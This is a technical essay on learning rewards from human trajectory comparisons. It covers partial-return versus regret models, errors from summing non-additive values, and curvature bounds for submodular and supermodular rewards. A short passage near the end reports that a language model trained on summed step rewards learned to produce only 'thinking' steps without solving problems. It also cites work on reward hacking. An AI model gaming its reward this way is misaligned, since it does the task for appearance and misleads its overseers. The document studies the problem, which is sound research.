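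Choosing the longer episode can be sensible. Researchers randomly assigned half of 682 colonoscopy patients to have the instrument left in place for about an extra minute, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as less bad and, Liersch and McKenzie note, were more likely to return for later colonoscopies. A patient who knew this in advance might accept the extra minute to make it easier to come back. That choice is consistent with summing, because the benefit of later examinations can outweigh the added discomfort. But the researchers hadn't told the patients about the extra minute, so their answers don't show that they would have agreed to it. The extra minute also might not help everyone. After pain ratings of 2, 5 and 8, an extra period rated 6 improves the peak-end score from −8 to −7 but makes the average slightly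 worse, so a patient who remembers the average would have a worse memory as well as more pain.

The preference for an improving life has a much stronger claim to being a value. A person can have it before either life begins, knowing that the sums are equal, so faulty memory can't explain it. She can also give a reason for it, which is that she wants her efforts to achieve something. But this reason doesn't support a preference for improvement in general, because it doesn't apply when the improvement comes from a lottery ticket. Someone who still preferred the improving life in that case would need another reason.

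It is less certain whether the preference for an improving life survives reflection. A description full of struggles, triumphs and disasters draws attention to the direction of a life, much as a chart with ten spaces draws attention to the total. An experimenter could describe the same lives year by year and see whether people still preferred the improving one. She could also test how much total well-being they would give up for improvement. If the declining life contains 50 units of well-being, would a person still choose an improving life with 48, or with 30? Someone who switches to the declining life when the improving one has 49 is using improvement as little more than a tiebreaker, so the sum would rarely be far from what she values.

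The same criteria apply to people who want some time in a bad health state but not too much. The students in Murcia expressed this preference more often when they saw all the durations together. The fuller view therefore moved them further from the sum, whereas comparing painful episodes directly moves people toward it. The display may have influenced the students too, but they were judging years still ahead of them, and many people would stand by wanting to stop before a hardship becomes unbearable.

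## Fitting summed rewards to human comparisons of trajectories

Designers often cannot write down a reward for what they want an agent to do, so they learn one from human judgments. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one, and a program searches for per-step rewards that would explain many such choices. This requires an assumption about how people judge a clip, usually that they add up the rewards of its steps.

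### From choices to rewards

A clip usually covers only part of a trajectory, so researchers call the sum of its rewards the partial return. In the partial-return model, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the partial return. This logistic curve gives 50% when the two sums are equal, 73% when A's sum is higher by 1 and 95% when it is higher by 3.

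To learn the rewards, the program starts with arbitrary values, uses the formula to calculate how probable they make the choices people made, and adjusts them to make those choices more probable. Suppose two clips are identical except that the robot brushes against a wall in one. If people pick the other clip 73% of the time, the learned reward for the step where the robot touches the wall will be about 1 lower than for the same step without contact. An agent then trains on the learned rewards as if a designer had written them.

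Researchers were still using this model in late 2026. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) fit a discounted sum to 350 human comparisons of routes for an off-road robot. They note that such comparisons do not determine the reward of each step, since a difference of 1 in total reward between two clips could come from one step or from ten. They therefore penalize rewards that are large or that change abruptly between steps. This makes the rewards easier to train on, but it also favors spreading credit over neighboring steps, whatever the person had in mind.

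### Judging what comes next

People may also judge a clip by where it leads. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. Clip A takes one step and clip B takes two, so their partial returns are −1 and −2, and the partial-return model favors A. But a person may well prefer B if it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

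For example, the robot might start in the second cell of a row of eight, with the treasure in the last cell, worth 10 on arrival. In clip A it moves one cell left, and in clip B it moves two cells right. One observer believes the row ends in a wall. Another believes it wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, in the treasure cell.

| Belief | Clip | Partial return | Value of the final cell | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
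|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | A | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wall | B | −2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Wraps around | A | −1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Wraps around | B | −2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value the person expects from the final state onward. Regret, applied here to a clip instead of a policy, is the value the agent gave up by not acting optimally. The observer who believes in the wall thinks the best route from the start is worth 4. Starting with clip A allows a return of at most 2, so its regret is 2. Both models predict that she will choose B and the other observer will choose A, even though both observers want the same thing.

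The models differ in what a program learns from somebody with false beliefs. Suppose there is a wall and the program has this information, but the person expects the row to wrap around. If the program treats her choice of A as a judgment of regret and assumes she knows about the wall, it must infer that she values being at the left end. The bootstrapped model has a separate term V for the value of the final state, so it can attribute her choice to a high V at the left end and leave the reward there unchanged.

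Marklund and Van Roy prove that a person's goals can be separated from her beliefs under two assumptions. Some per-step reward must represent her preferences over complete futures, and she must judge every clip by imagining the future in one consistent way. If r and V fit all her choices, then r is a correct reward, even if her beliefs are false. The first assumption is a version of the conditions for summing rewards, so the theorem applies only to people whose values can be represented by summed rewards.

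The separation also takes a lot of data. In a simulation on a 25-cell grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two artificial people with different beliefs. They excluded all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the rewards' range.

### What people judge when nobody tells them

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could be steered toward one preference model or another. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Subjects first learned a driving game in which a van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

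In one experiment, the researchers displayed each path's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, while a control group of 42 saw neither. In the others, with nine or ten people per group, they trained subjects to use one of the two quantities or only changed the question. Control subjects in these smaller experiments answered "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers steered toward that model:

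| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Regret predicted the control group's choices better in every row. People can compare sums when asked to, but most seem to look ahead otherwise. Trained subjects also agreed more with the regret rule (6.3 on a seven-point scale) than with the partial-return rule (4.2).

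These results aren't evidence against summing rewards, because the researchers had taught every participant a score that is a sum, and the regret of a path is also a sum over its steps. The partial-return model did badly because it leaves out rewards that come after the clip ends.

The later experiments are small, and their significance tests treat answers as independent, although each person gave about fifty. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The direction of the control results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

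When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit partial returns to the answers of people trained to compare partial returns, the resulting agents still often performed poorly. In clips of equal length, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises both sums equally, so people's choices don't determine whether an ordinary step should gain or lose points. An agent that loses points on each step hurries to the destination, while one that gains them may drive around forever. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which only one path had already reached the destination made good behavior more common.

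A poor model of how people choose may mainly increase the amount of data needed. In an earlier study of the same delivery task, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), both models led to near-optimal behavior when the training sets were large, but the regret model did so more often when they were small. Fitting a sum can still work, partly because the learned per-step values may be advantages, which measure how each step compares with the best available one. Maximizing advantages leads to good behavior as long as the person understands the environment. If she wrongly believes the row of cells wraps around, the agent learns to keep pushing against the wall.

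### Regret in language models

When a language model's entire answer counts as one step, there are no step rewards to add up, so the choice of preference model hardly matters. But it does matter when people judge part of a chain of reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge an unfinished solution by how it is likely to continue and by what the writer could have done instead.

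Their method, RePO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward. DPO scores a step by how much more probable it is under the model in training than under a reference model. RePO subtracts a penalty for how far the rest of the solution strays from what the best policy would do:

score = α × [log(π/πref) − D]

Here π and πref are the two probabilities, D is the expected divergence over the remaining steps and α sets the scale.

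On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, RePO had a length-corrected win rate of 55.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.9% for DPO. But KTO, which is based on loss aversion instead of regret, reached 52.3% and scored higher than RePO on Arena-Hard, 63.9% to 60.1%. RePO's advantage over DPO therefore may not come from regret.

Kim and colleagues also cut off the ends of correct solutions and labeled the fragments as worse than the complete versions. Training on 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's accuracy on grade-school math from 72.6% to 77.7% in a smaller Qwen model but left RePO at about 80%. This suggests that RePO already penalized unfinished work. The results support RePO as a training method, but they do not directly test how people judge, because the preference data were synthetic or came from checking answers to math problems.

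### How beliefs can imitate an interaction

Expectations about the future can make additive values look non-additive. Suppose a robot can pick up one half of a key in the first step of a clip and the other half in the second, and the two halves together open a door. The observer assigns a reward of 10 to getting through the door and 0 to everything else, so her values are additive over time.

If the clip stops before the robot reaches the door, she will judge it by what she expects to happen next. Picking up both halves is worth 10 to her, and picking up one or neither is worth 0. If these values were sums over the two steps, the clips with both halves and with neither would have the same total as the two clips with only one half. The totals are 10 and 0, so an analyst would find an interaction of +10. It arises because the lock needs both halves and she knows this. If the clip continued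 until the robot opened the door or gave up, the 10 would appear as the reward for a single step.

Comparing complete trajectories with the same start and end removes this confusion. The expected value of the final state is then the same for both and cancels, so the difference in bootstrapped returns equals the difference in partial returns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that regret and partial return also lead to the same preferences if the two trajectories start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and every action has a predictable result. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask for comparisons of full trajectories partly to reduce errors from a wrong model of choice.

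Luck can cause the confusion again, because someone who judges decisions may prefer a sensible bet that lost to a lottery ticket that won, even if she would rather have the winnings. The end states must also match in everything that affects the future, so two robots at the same door are in different states if one has an empty battery.

Full trajectories take longer to watch than short segments, and a person who judges a long one from memory may neglect its duration or give too much weight to its worst moment.

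### Where the credit for a combination goes

Suppose the comparisons are free of such confusions and the person's values do contain an interaction, as in the earlier example where two good steps (GG) are worth 1, one good and one bad (GB or BG) are worth 0.6, and two bad ones (BB) are worth 0. Suppose also that her choices follow the logistic curve for her true values. Fitting an undiscounted sum of fixed rewards to these clips estimates only one number, the advantage of a good step over a bad one.

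One training set comes from a competent agent and compares GG with clips that contain one bad step. The true difference is always 0.4, so the program learns that a good step is worth 0.4 more than a bad one. Another training set comes from a clumsy agent and compares clips that contain one good step with BB. The true difference is now 0.6, so the program learns that a good step is worth 0.6 more. The two learned rewards differ even though the person is the same, and each fits its own training set perfectly.

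If the data contain only comparisons of GG with BB, the program divides the difference of 1 equally between the two steps and learns 0.5 for a good step. An equal mixture of the first two training sets also gives about 0.5. But a good step is always worth either 0.4 or 0.6 to her. Because the program sums per-step rewards, it has to assign the value of the combination to individual steps, and the mix of training data determines how much it assigns to each.

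These differences can change what an agent does. Suppose each good step uses energy worth 0.5. Taking one good step is then best, with a net value of 0.1, while taking two or none has a net value of 0. The agent that learned a reward of 0.4 per good step takes none, and the one that learned 0.6 takes two.

Checking the program's predictions on new comparisons may not reveal the problem. All three learned rewards correctly predict that she will usually choose the clip with more good steps. The interaction shows up only in how often she chooses it, which is 60% of the time when the true difference is 0.4 and 65% when it is 0.6. A researcher would need roughly 1,700 independent answers to each kind of question to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If she were five times as sensitive to differences in value, the two rates would be 88% and 95%, and about 230 answers to each would be enough.

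People's beliefs about the future make a summed reward depend on the training data in the same way. Marklund and Van Roy consider two actions worth 0 and 0.5, either of which can lead to a promising state with an expected value of 1 or a poor one with an expected value of −1. Suppose most comparisons are between a clip where the worse action leads to the promising state and a clip where the better action leads to the poor state. People will favor the first clip, which is worth 1 in total, over the second, which is worth −0.5. A summed model then learns that the worse action is better. This happens even if people's expectations are correct, and more comparisons of the same kind don't help.

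### Scoring whole trajectories or adding a small memory

A program can avoid dividing credit among steps by learning a score for the whole trajectory, but it then has many more numbers to learn. For ten steps that are each good or bad, a fixed-reward sum has one number to learn, the difference in reward between a good step and a bad one. A time-indexed sum has ten, one for each step, and adding a term for every pair of steps raises the total to 55. Giving each of the 1,024 trajectories its own value requires 1,023 numbers, because one trajectory serves as the zero point.

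Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, reduce this number by describing each trajectory with a list of features. A person grades each trajectory on a scale such as 0 to 4, and the program learns how the features affect the probability of each grade. A feature can describe a combination, such as "both steps were good", but the designer has to think of it first.

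Elahi and colleagues prove that the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the average loss takes about four times as many episodes. The guarantee is loose, because doubling the limit on the size of the feature weights from 1 to 2 multiplies the main part of the bound by at least 2,900. They drop these constants in their simulations. They also search only policies that depend on the current state alone, because policies with memory often take too much computation in long tasks. An agent can therefore learn that a person cares about a combination and still be unable to act on it.

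A small memory is often enough. In the two-step example, the program only needs to record whether a good step has already occurred. It can then give the first good step 0.6 and the second 0.4, which reproduces all four values exactly. The program must now learn two rewards for a good step instead of one, and the training data must include both first and second good steps. If a person judges an episode by its worst moment, on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, the program needs eleven memory states to track the worst rating so far.

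In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) build such a memory with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. For a task with several subgoals, the automaton tracks how many the agent has completed in the right order. The program ranks trajectories by this number and by the distance to the next subgoal, then learns rewards that can depend on both the agent's state and the automaton's. With twenty agent states and five automaton states, it has to cover 100 combinations instead of twenty.

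But in this method the automaton also supplies the preferences, so nobody has to judge trajectories. The experiments show that an agent can learn a history-dependent task once someone specifies which history matters. Learning which history matters from human comparisons is harder and would take more data.

### A proposed swap test for trajectories

The health experiments suggest a way to check, before training an agent, whether a memory is necessary. The following design is a proposal and has no results yet.

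Imagine a self-driving wheelchair that takes a passenger from a hospital ward to the garden. Each half of the ride can be smooth, uneven or rough. All rides start at the same place, pass the same doorway halfway and reach the garden at the same time, so any first half can precede any second half and expectations about what comes later cancel. The passenger watches the clips and then chooses between two gambles:

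| | With probability p | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, option A | uneven, smooth | uneven, uneven |
| Question 1, option B | smooth, smooth | rough, uneven |
| Question 2, option A | uneven, uneven | uneven, rough |
| Question 2, option B | smooth, uneven | rough, rough |

This is the generalized marginality test applied to stretches of a ride instead of periods of health. Only the second half of the ride changes between the questions, so if the passenger's values are additive over time, the same p should make her indifferent in each question.

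Suppose instead that a passenger who maximizes expected utility multiplies the values of the two halves, where a smooth half is worth 1, an uneven half 0.8 and a rough half 0.4. Her p would fall from 0.62 to 0.50. This 0.12 drop is larger than the 0.08 that Bleichrodt and Filko set out to detect, so a sample like theirs might be enough if answers about rides are no noisier than answers about health. The second half of the ride has to differ between the two outcomes of each gamble, because otherwise a passenger who multiplies would also pass the test.

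Similar questions can be asked too far apart or too close together. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined feedback from 50 people who rated agents in real time and found that the raters gave similar behavior quite different ratings, which they attribute to standards that shift during a session. They therefore compare only ratings given within five seconds of each other. But people who see two similar questions in a row may ignore whatever the options share and repeat their answer. An experimenter could put a few unrelated questions in between and repeat the first question at the end to measure how much p changes when the question stays the same.

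Two control groups would show whether the test works. The experimenter would teach one group a points system that adds the two halves and the other group one that subtracts points when both halves are rough. Both groups would then choose by points. If p moves as much in the first group as in the second, the test measures confusion about gambles. If it moves only in the second, a shift among passengers judging by their own values would be good evidence of an interaction. The experimenter should report individual answers as well as the median, because opposite interactions can cancel out in the median. A shift that most passengers share would justify adding a record of the first half of the ride to the wheelchair's state.

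## How much an agent loses by maximizing the nearest sum

A designer who finds an interaction can add memory to the agent's state, or keep the summed reward and accept that the agent will sometimes choose badly. Keeping the sum is reasonable if the loss is small, and the size of the sum's errors limits that loss.

### Twice the largest error

Let U(τ) be the true value of a trajectory τ and S(τ) the sum of its rewards, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Any policy's expected values under U and S then also differ by at most ε, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest one. Let π* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the policy with the highest expected sum. Then

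U(π*) ≤ S(π*) + ε ≤ S(π̂) + ε ≤ U(π̂) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because no policy has a higher sum than π̂, and the other two follow from the limit on errors. The regret of π̂ is therefore at most 2ε. In the first section, the delivery robot lost 1 point by taking the lobby. Errors there could reach 0.6, so it could not have lost more than 1.2.

The two-period example shows that the bound can't be improved. The person values GG at 1, GB and BG at 0.6 and BB at 0. The interaction is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.2, but for any sum it is 0. The sizes of a sum's four errors must therefore total at least 0.2, so at least one error is 0.05 or more. Rewards of 0.525 for a good step and 0.025 for a bad one give sums of 1.05, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, each off by exactly 0.05.

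An agent with these rewards values a coin toss between GG and BB at 0.55, the same as a toss between GB and BG. If it picks the toss between GG and BB, the person gets 0.5 instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.1, which is exactly 2ε.

Overestimates and underestimates don't do equal harm, though the bound treats them alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a finer version, which implies that the regret is at most the amount by which the sum underestimates the best policy, plus the largest amount by which it overestimates any policy. Suppose a robot's best route is worth 5. Underestimating a hundred poor routes by 3 points each does no harm, because the robot wouldn't take them anyway. But if the sum overestimates a single route worth 1 by 5 points, that route scores 6 and the robot loses 4 points by taking it.

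### How the error grows with length

Longer trajectories leave more room for interactions. Suppose each good step is worth a by itself, bad steps are worth nothing, and every pair of good steps adds a further c. A trajectory with n good steps is then worth

an + cn(n − 1)/2.

To find how large the nearest sum's error must be, take an even number of steps T and compare two pairs of trajectories. The first pair is the all-good and all-bad trajectories. The second is a trajectory that is good only in its first half and one that is good only in its second half. Any sum gives the two pairs equal totals, but their true totals differ by c for each combination of a first-half step with a second-half step, which comes to c(T/2)² = cT²/4. The sizes of the sum's errors on the four trajectories must therefore add up to at least cT²/4, so at least one error is cT²/16 or more. A sum with the same reward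 for every good step, plus a suitable constant, keeps the largest error to cT²/16. For odd T the error is slightly smaller.

The error grows much more slowly if only neighboring steps interact. Each of the T − 1 neighboring pairs is then a copy of the two-period example, and a sum can fit its interaction with an error of c/4. Adding up these fits gives a total error of at most (T − 1)c/4. Comparing the all-good and all-bad trajectories with the two alternating ones shows that no sum does better.

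The table shows the errors when a good step is worth 1 by itself and c is 0.01:

| Steps | Value if all steps are good and every pair interacts | Error, every pair interacts | Error, only neighbors interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.45 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 149.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 5,995 | 625 | 2.5 |

If every pair of steps interacts and each interaction is worth one hundredth of a step, the error is about 0.6% of the all-good value after ten steps and 10% after a thousand. It never exceeds an eighth of that value, because interactions eventually make up nearly all of the value too. If only neighboring steps interact, the error stays near 0.25% at any length. So a designer needs to know both how strongly steps interact and how far apart they can be and still affect each other's value.

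Interactions can also weaken as good steps accumulate. If the pattern in the two-period example continues, each good step closes a third of the remaining gap between total value and 1.8. The nearest sum over ten steps then assigns about 0.18 to each good step, with an error of 0.37. Suppose each good step uses energy worth 0.2. An agent that maximizes the sum takes no good steps, because each appears to add less value than it uses. But the first three would add 0.6, 0.4 and 0.27, so the agent loses a net value of 0.67 by skipping them, which is close to the limit of 0.74.

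### Estimating the error from comparisons

A designer without a formula for the true value can still learn something about the error by comparing trajectories. Let U(A) be the value of a trajectory whose good steps are exactly those in the set A, with all other steps bad. If value is a sum of per-step rewards, then U(A) + U(B) = U(A ∪ B) + U(A ∩ B), because each step is good in the same number of trajectories on both sides. Let δ be the largest gap between the two sides over all A and B.

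*Approximate Modularity Revisited* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2016) shows that the nearest sum errs by at least δ/4, for the same reason as in the two-period example, and by less than 12.65δ, however long the trajectory is. The error is at most δ/2 if the value depends only on the number of good steps, if other steps never raise a step's value, or if they never lower it. The growth in the table is consistent with these bounds because δ itself grows with length.

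The factor of 12.65 may be far too high, since the worst case that Feige and colleagues found has an error of only δ. The guarantee is weaker if the designer compares only sets that don't overlap. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) lowered the factor for that case from 38.8 to 18.71, assuming the sum gives the empty set a value of 0. The true factor in that case is at least 3.

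These results are hard to apply in full. Finding δ for ten steps means checking about a million pairs of sets, and the number quadruples with every added step. Even if the designer knows that a good sum exists, they still have to find it. Feige and colleagues give a method that uses the values of a number of trajectories proportional to T, but the error of the sum it finds can exceed that of a nearby sum by a factor that grows with the square root of T. An earlier result they cite shows that no method using a manageable number of values can do much better in the worst case.

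### Steps that substitute for each other

An error of 5 matters less when the best policy is worth 1,000 than when it is worth 10. Bounds based on curvature limit the share of the best policy's value that an agent can lose.

These limits require that doing nothing is worth 0 and that an additional step never lowers the value of a trajectory. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) treats a trajectory as a set of visits, each a state at a particular time. The value is submodular if a visit adds at least as much to a smaller set as to any larger set that includes the smaller one. Visits can then substitute for each other but never make each other more valuable. For example, a second photograph of the same building usually adds less than the first.

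For a submodular value, the curvature is

k = 1 − (the smallest fraction of its stand-alone value that any visit adds when all other possible visits are present).

If k is 0, a visit always adds its full stand-alone value, so the total is the sum of those values. If k is 1, some visit can add nothing. In the two-period example, if we count only good steps as visits, a good step is worth 0.6 alone and adds 0.4 after another good step, so k = 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3.

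Now suppose an agent receives the stand-alone value of every visit as its reward. Let M(τ) be the sum of these rewards, τ̂ the trajectory with the highest M, and τ* the trajectory with the highest true value. Then

U(τ̂) ≥ (1 − k)M(τ̂) ≥ (1 − k)M(τ*) ≥ (1 − k)U(τ*).

If we build up τ̂ one visit at a time, each visit adds at least 1 − k times its stand-alone value, by the definition of curvature. This gives the first inequality. The second holds because τ̂ maximizes M. The third holds because, when visits only substitute for each other, no visit in τ* adds more than its stand-alone value. The agent therefore gets at least a fraction 1 − k of the best possible value. Averaging over trajectories extends the argument to environments with chance events. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) prove the same guarantee for their learning algorithm, even compared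 with policies that remember the whole past.

Suppose a drone can take ten photographs. The first photograph of a site is worth 1 and each further photograph of the same site is worth 0.5, so k is 0.5. The stand-alone sum is the same for ten photographs of one site as for one photograph of each of ten sites. The drone may photograph one site ten times, for a true value of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 instead of 10. This is 55% of the best value, slightly more than the guaranteed 50%.

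The guarantee no longer holds when repeated visits add nothing. Prajapat and colleagues tested this case with a simulated drone that surveys gorilla nests. Covering an area twice is worth no more than covering it once, but the stand-alone reward counts it in full every time. An agent trained on that reward got stuck over a region with many nests. A simulated four-legged robot meant to explore its surroundings learned to stand still, and a racing car meant to see as much of the track as possible stopped near the start. Agents rewarded only for what each visit added to the previous ones learned to explore and to drive around the track.

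Even so, an agent that maximizes the stand-alone sum over T visits gets at least 1/T of the best possible value. Its trajectory is worth at least as much as its best single visit, which is worth at least M(τ̂)/T, and M(τ̂) is at least U(τ*). The drone over the gorilla nests did badly, but it still surveyed one good area. This bound assumes that visits never do harm. If each visit uses energy, the energy used on repeated visits can outweigh the value of all of them.

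### Steps that are worth little alone

The value is supermodular if a visit adds at least as much to a set of visits as to any of its subsets, so that visits complement each other. *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) introduced a matching curvature k for this case, equal to 1 minus the smallest ratio of a visit's value alone to the value it adds when all others are present. For the person who values GG at 1 and one good period at 0.4, a good period adds 0.4 alone and 0.6 after another one, so k is 1 − 0.4/0.6, which is again 1/3.

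De Santi and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 limits the loss from replacing the true value with a single sum. To build the sum, the designer starts from some policy and makes an additive approximation around each trajectory it can produce. Each approximation is exact for its own trajectory and never too high for any other. Their average therefore never overrates a policy, though it can underrate even the starting one. The agent then maximizes this average, which is itself a sum of per-step rewards. As a share of the best possible value, its loss is at most k for substitutes and at most (2k − k²)/(1 − k) for complements:

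| Curvature k | Limit on the loss, substitutes | Limit on the loss, complements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 107% |

An agent whose value can't fall below zero can't lose more than 100%, so the limit for complements is uninformative once k exceeds about 0.38. If a task has both kinds of interaction, the limit is at least as high as the one for its complementary part.

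However, the threshold of 0.38 comes from allowing any starting policy, and a designer who sums stand-alone values can do better. When visits complement each other, a trajectory is worth at least the sum of the stand-alone values of its visits, so this sum never overrates anything. A lemma in De Santi and colleagues' proof shows that it also never falls below 1 − k times the true value. Therefore

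U(τ̂) ≥ M(τ̂) ≥ M(τ*) ≥ (1 − k)U(τ*),

and the agent loses at most a share k, the same as with substitutes.

Complements are still the more dangerous case, because k is often close to 1 and there is no equivalent of the 1/T protection. Suppose the footbridge that needs ten months of work is worth 1 if finished and nothing otherwise. Each month has a stand-alone value of 0, so an agent that sums these values has no reason to start and can lose all of the bridge's value. De Santi and colleagues list this kind of goal, in which an agent must visit every state in a set, among their supermodular rewards.

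The nearest sum gives each month of work on the bridge a reward of 0.1 and subtracts a constant of 0.45, which makes the largest error ε = 0.45. The agent now has a reason to start, but it also gets credit for unfinished work, so it can still choose badly. Suppose only nine months remain before the funding ends, and the town could use them to build a playground worth 0.89 instead. Nine months of bridge work earn 0.9 before the constant is subtracted, so the agent works on a bridge it cannot finish. It loses 0.89, just under 2ε.

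A reward for completion fixes this if the final state shows whether the bridge is standing, as the first section explained. The danger remains for tasks whose final state doesn't show whether they were completed, such as an inspection that is useful only if the inspector checked every valve.

Long chains of reasoning are another example, since one wrong step can ruin a solution however good the others are. In *Stop Summation* (2025), researchers trained a language model with a separate reward for each reasoning step. When they summed the rewards, the model learned to write only "thinking" steps without ever solving the problem. They avoided this by letting the worst step determine the score. Complementarity is probably only part of the explanation, because a sum of positive rewards also favors longer answers.

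### Replacing one sum with a series of sums

De Santi and colleagues build an additive reward around the agent's current trajectory, use an ordinary planner to find the best trajectory for that reward, and then build a new reward around the result. They repeat this until the true value stops improving.

When visits are substitutes, the method puts all possible visits in order, with those on the current trajectory first, and rewards each visit with the value it adds to the visits before it. When visits are complements, the method rewards each visit on the current trajectory with the value the trajectory would lose without it, and any other visit with its stand-alone value. The method adds a constant so that the total is exact for the current trajectory.

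Write m for the additive approximation around the current trajectory τ, and τ′ for the trajectory that maximizes m. In an environment without chance events, the true value can't fall from one round to the next:

U(τ) = m(τ) ≤ m(τ′) ≤ U(τ′).

The equality holds because m is exact at τ, and the last inequality holds because m never overrates a trajectory.

In the previous section's example, each good step uses energy worth 0.5, and the best choice is to take exactly one. The method finds this plan even if it starts with no good steps. It rewards the first good step with 0.6 and the second with 0.4, so the agent takes the first and skips the second.

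With complements, the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose one good step is worth 0.4 and two are worth 1, and each uses energy worth 0.45. Taking both is best, with a net value of 0.1. If the method starts with no good steps, it assigns each a value of 0.4, which is less than the energy used, so the agent takes neither. If it starts with both, it assigns each a value of 0.6, so the agent keeps them. The rule that value never falls therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, and a designer should try several starting points.

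When actions have uncertain results, the method samples trajectories from the current policy and averages the additive rewards built around them. Improvement is then no longer guaranteed in every round, but the limits in Theorem 7.1 still apply.

De Santi and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 cells, comparing it with an agent that maximized the sum of stand-alone values:

- In one task, the agent chose ten places to measure an unknown quantity, and nearby measurements gave overlapping information.
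- In another, it tried to cover a large area while also collecting groups of cells that were worth more together. One move in ten went astray.
- In a third, it had to cover as much area as possible without entering unsafe cells.

The repeated method clearly did better in all three tasks. In the measurement task it came close to the best possible result, which the researchers could calculate because the trajectories were short and the moves predictable. The order of the visits also mattered. In a separate 31-step test, one order produced a trajectory covering 56 cells, while an order that put the most informative unvisited cells first produced one covering 64.

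The method also worked well on the groups of cells, where k was close to 1 and the theory guaranteed nothing. But visiting several cells in a group was worth the square of their number, so the planner could gain by approaching a group even if it visited only one cell. The footbridge is worth nothing until it is complete, so these results are weak evidence that the method would finish it.

To use the method, the designer must also know the environment and the true value function, and be able to split that function into a part with substitutes and a part with complements. The method makes planning easier but does not help the designer discover what people value.

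### Why no efficient method works in every case

A better algorithm can't remove the problem with complements entirely. De Santi and colleagues prove that for tasks with both substitutes and complements, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − k of the best value, where k is the curvature of the complementary part. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe. It extends a result that Bai and Bilmes proved for choosing a limited number of items from a list. Bai and Bilmes also showed that if nothing limits the curvature, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction. When all interactions are complements, the stand-alone sum already guarantees 1 − k.

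Suppose an agent must choose 10 of 100 sites to inspect, and only one set of ten has any value. There are about 17 trillion possible sets, and a set with nine correct sites is worth no more than a set with none. If the agent can learn about the value only by trying sets, it learns almost nothing from a failed attempt about which set to try next.

Substitutes are easier to handle when an agent can pick any items it likes. Repeatedly picking the item that adds the most guarantees about 63% of the best value, even if k is 1. But an agent on a trajectory can't jump from one state to any other, and a visit that adds a lot now may lead to a dead end. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with this restriction, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value, even if every action has a predictable result. Their proof relies on a standard assumption about which problems are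 hard. The fraction an efficient algorithm can guarantee must shrink as the best value grows, roughly in proportion to one over the logarithm of that value.

These are worst-case results, and many real tasks are easier. If a small memory captures all the interactions, as in the two-period example, an agent can add that memory to its state and find the best policy exactly. The hard cases are those where too many facts about the past matter.

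### Several agents and a short memory

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the results for substitutes to teams. Its example is a fleet of drones monitoring traffic. A drone sees every road connected to its position, and information about a road is worth less if a drone has monitored that road recently.

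Ordinary curvature is useless for such a team. If four drones at neighboring junctions already see all the roads around a fifth, the fifth adds nothing, so k is 1. This is true even if the team's value adds up exactly over time, because the drones substitute for each other at a single moment.

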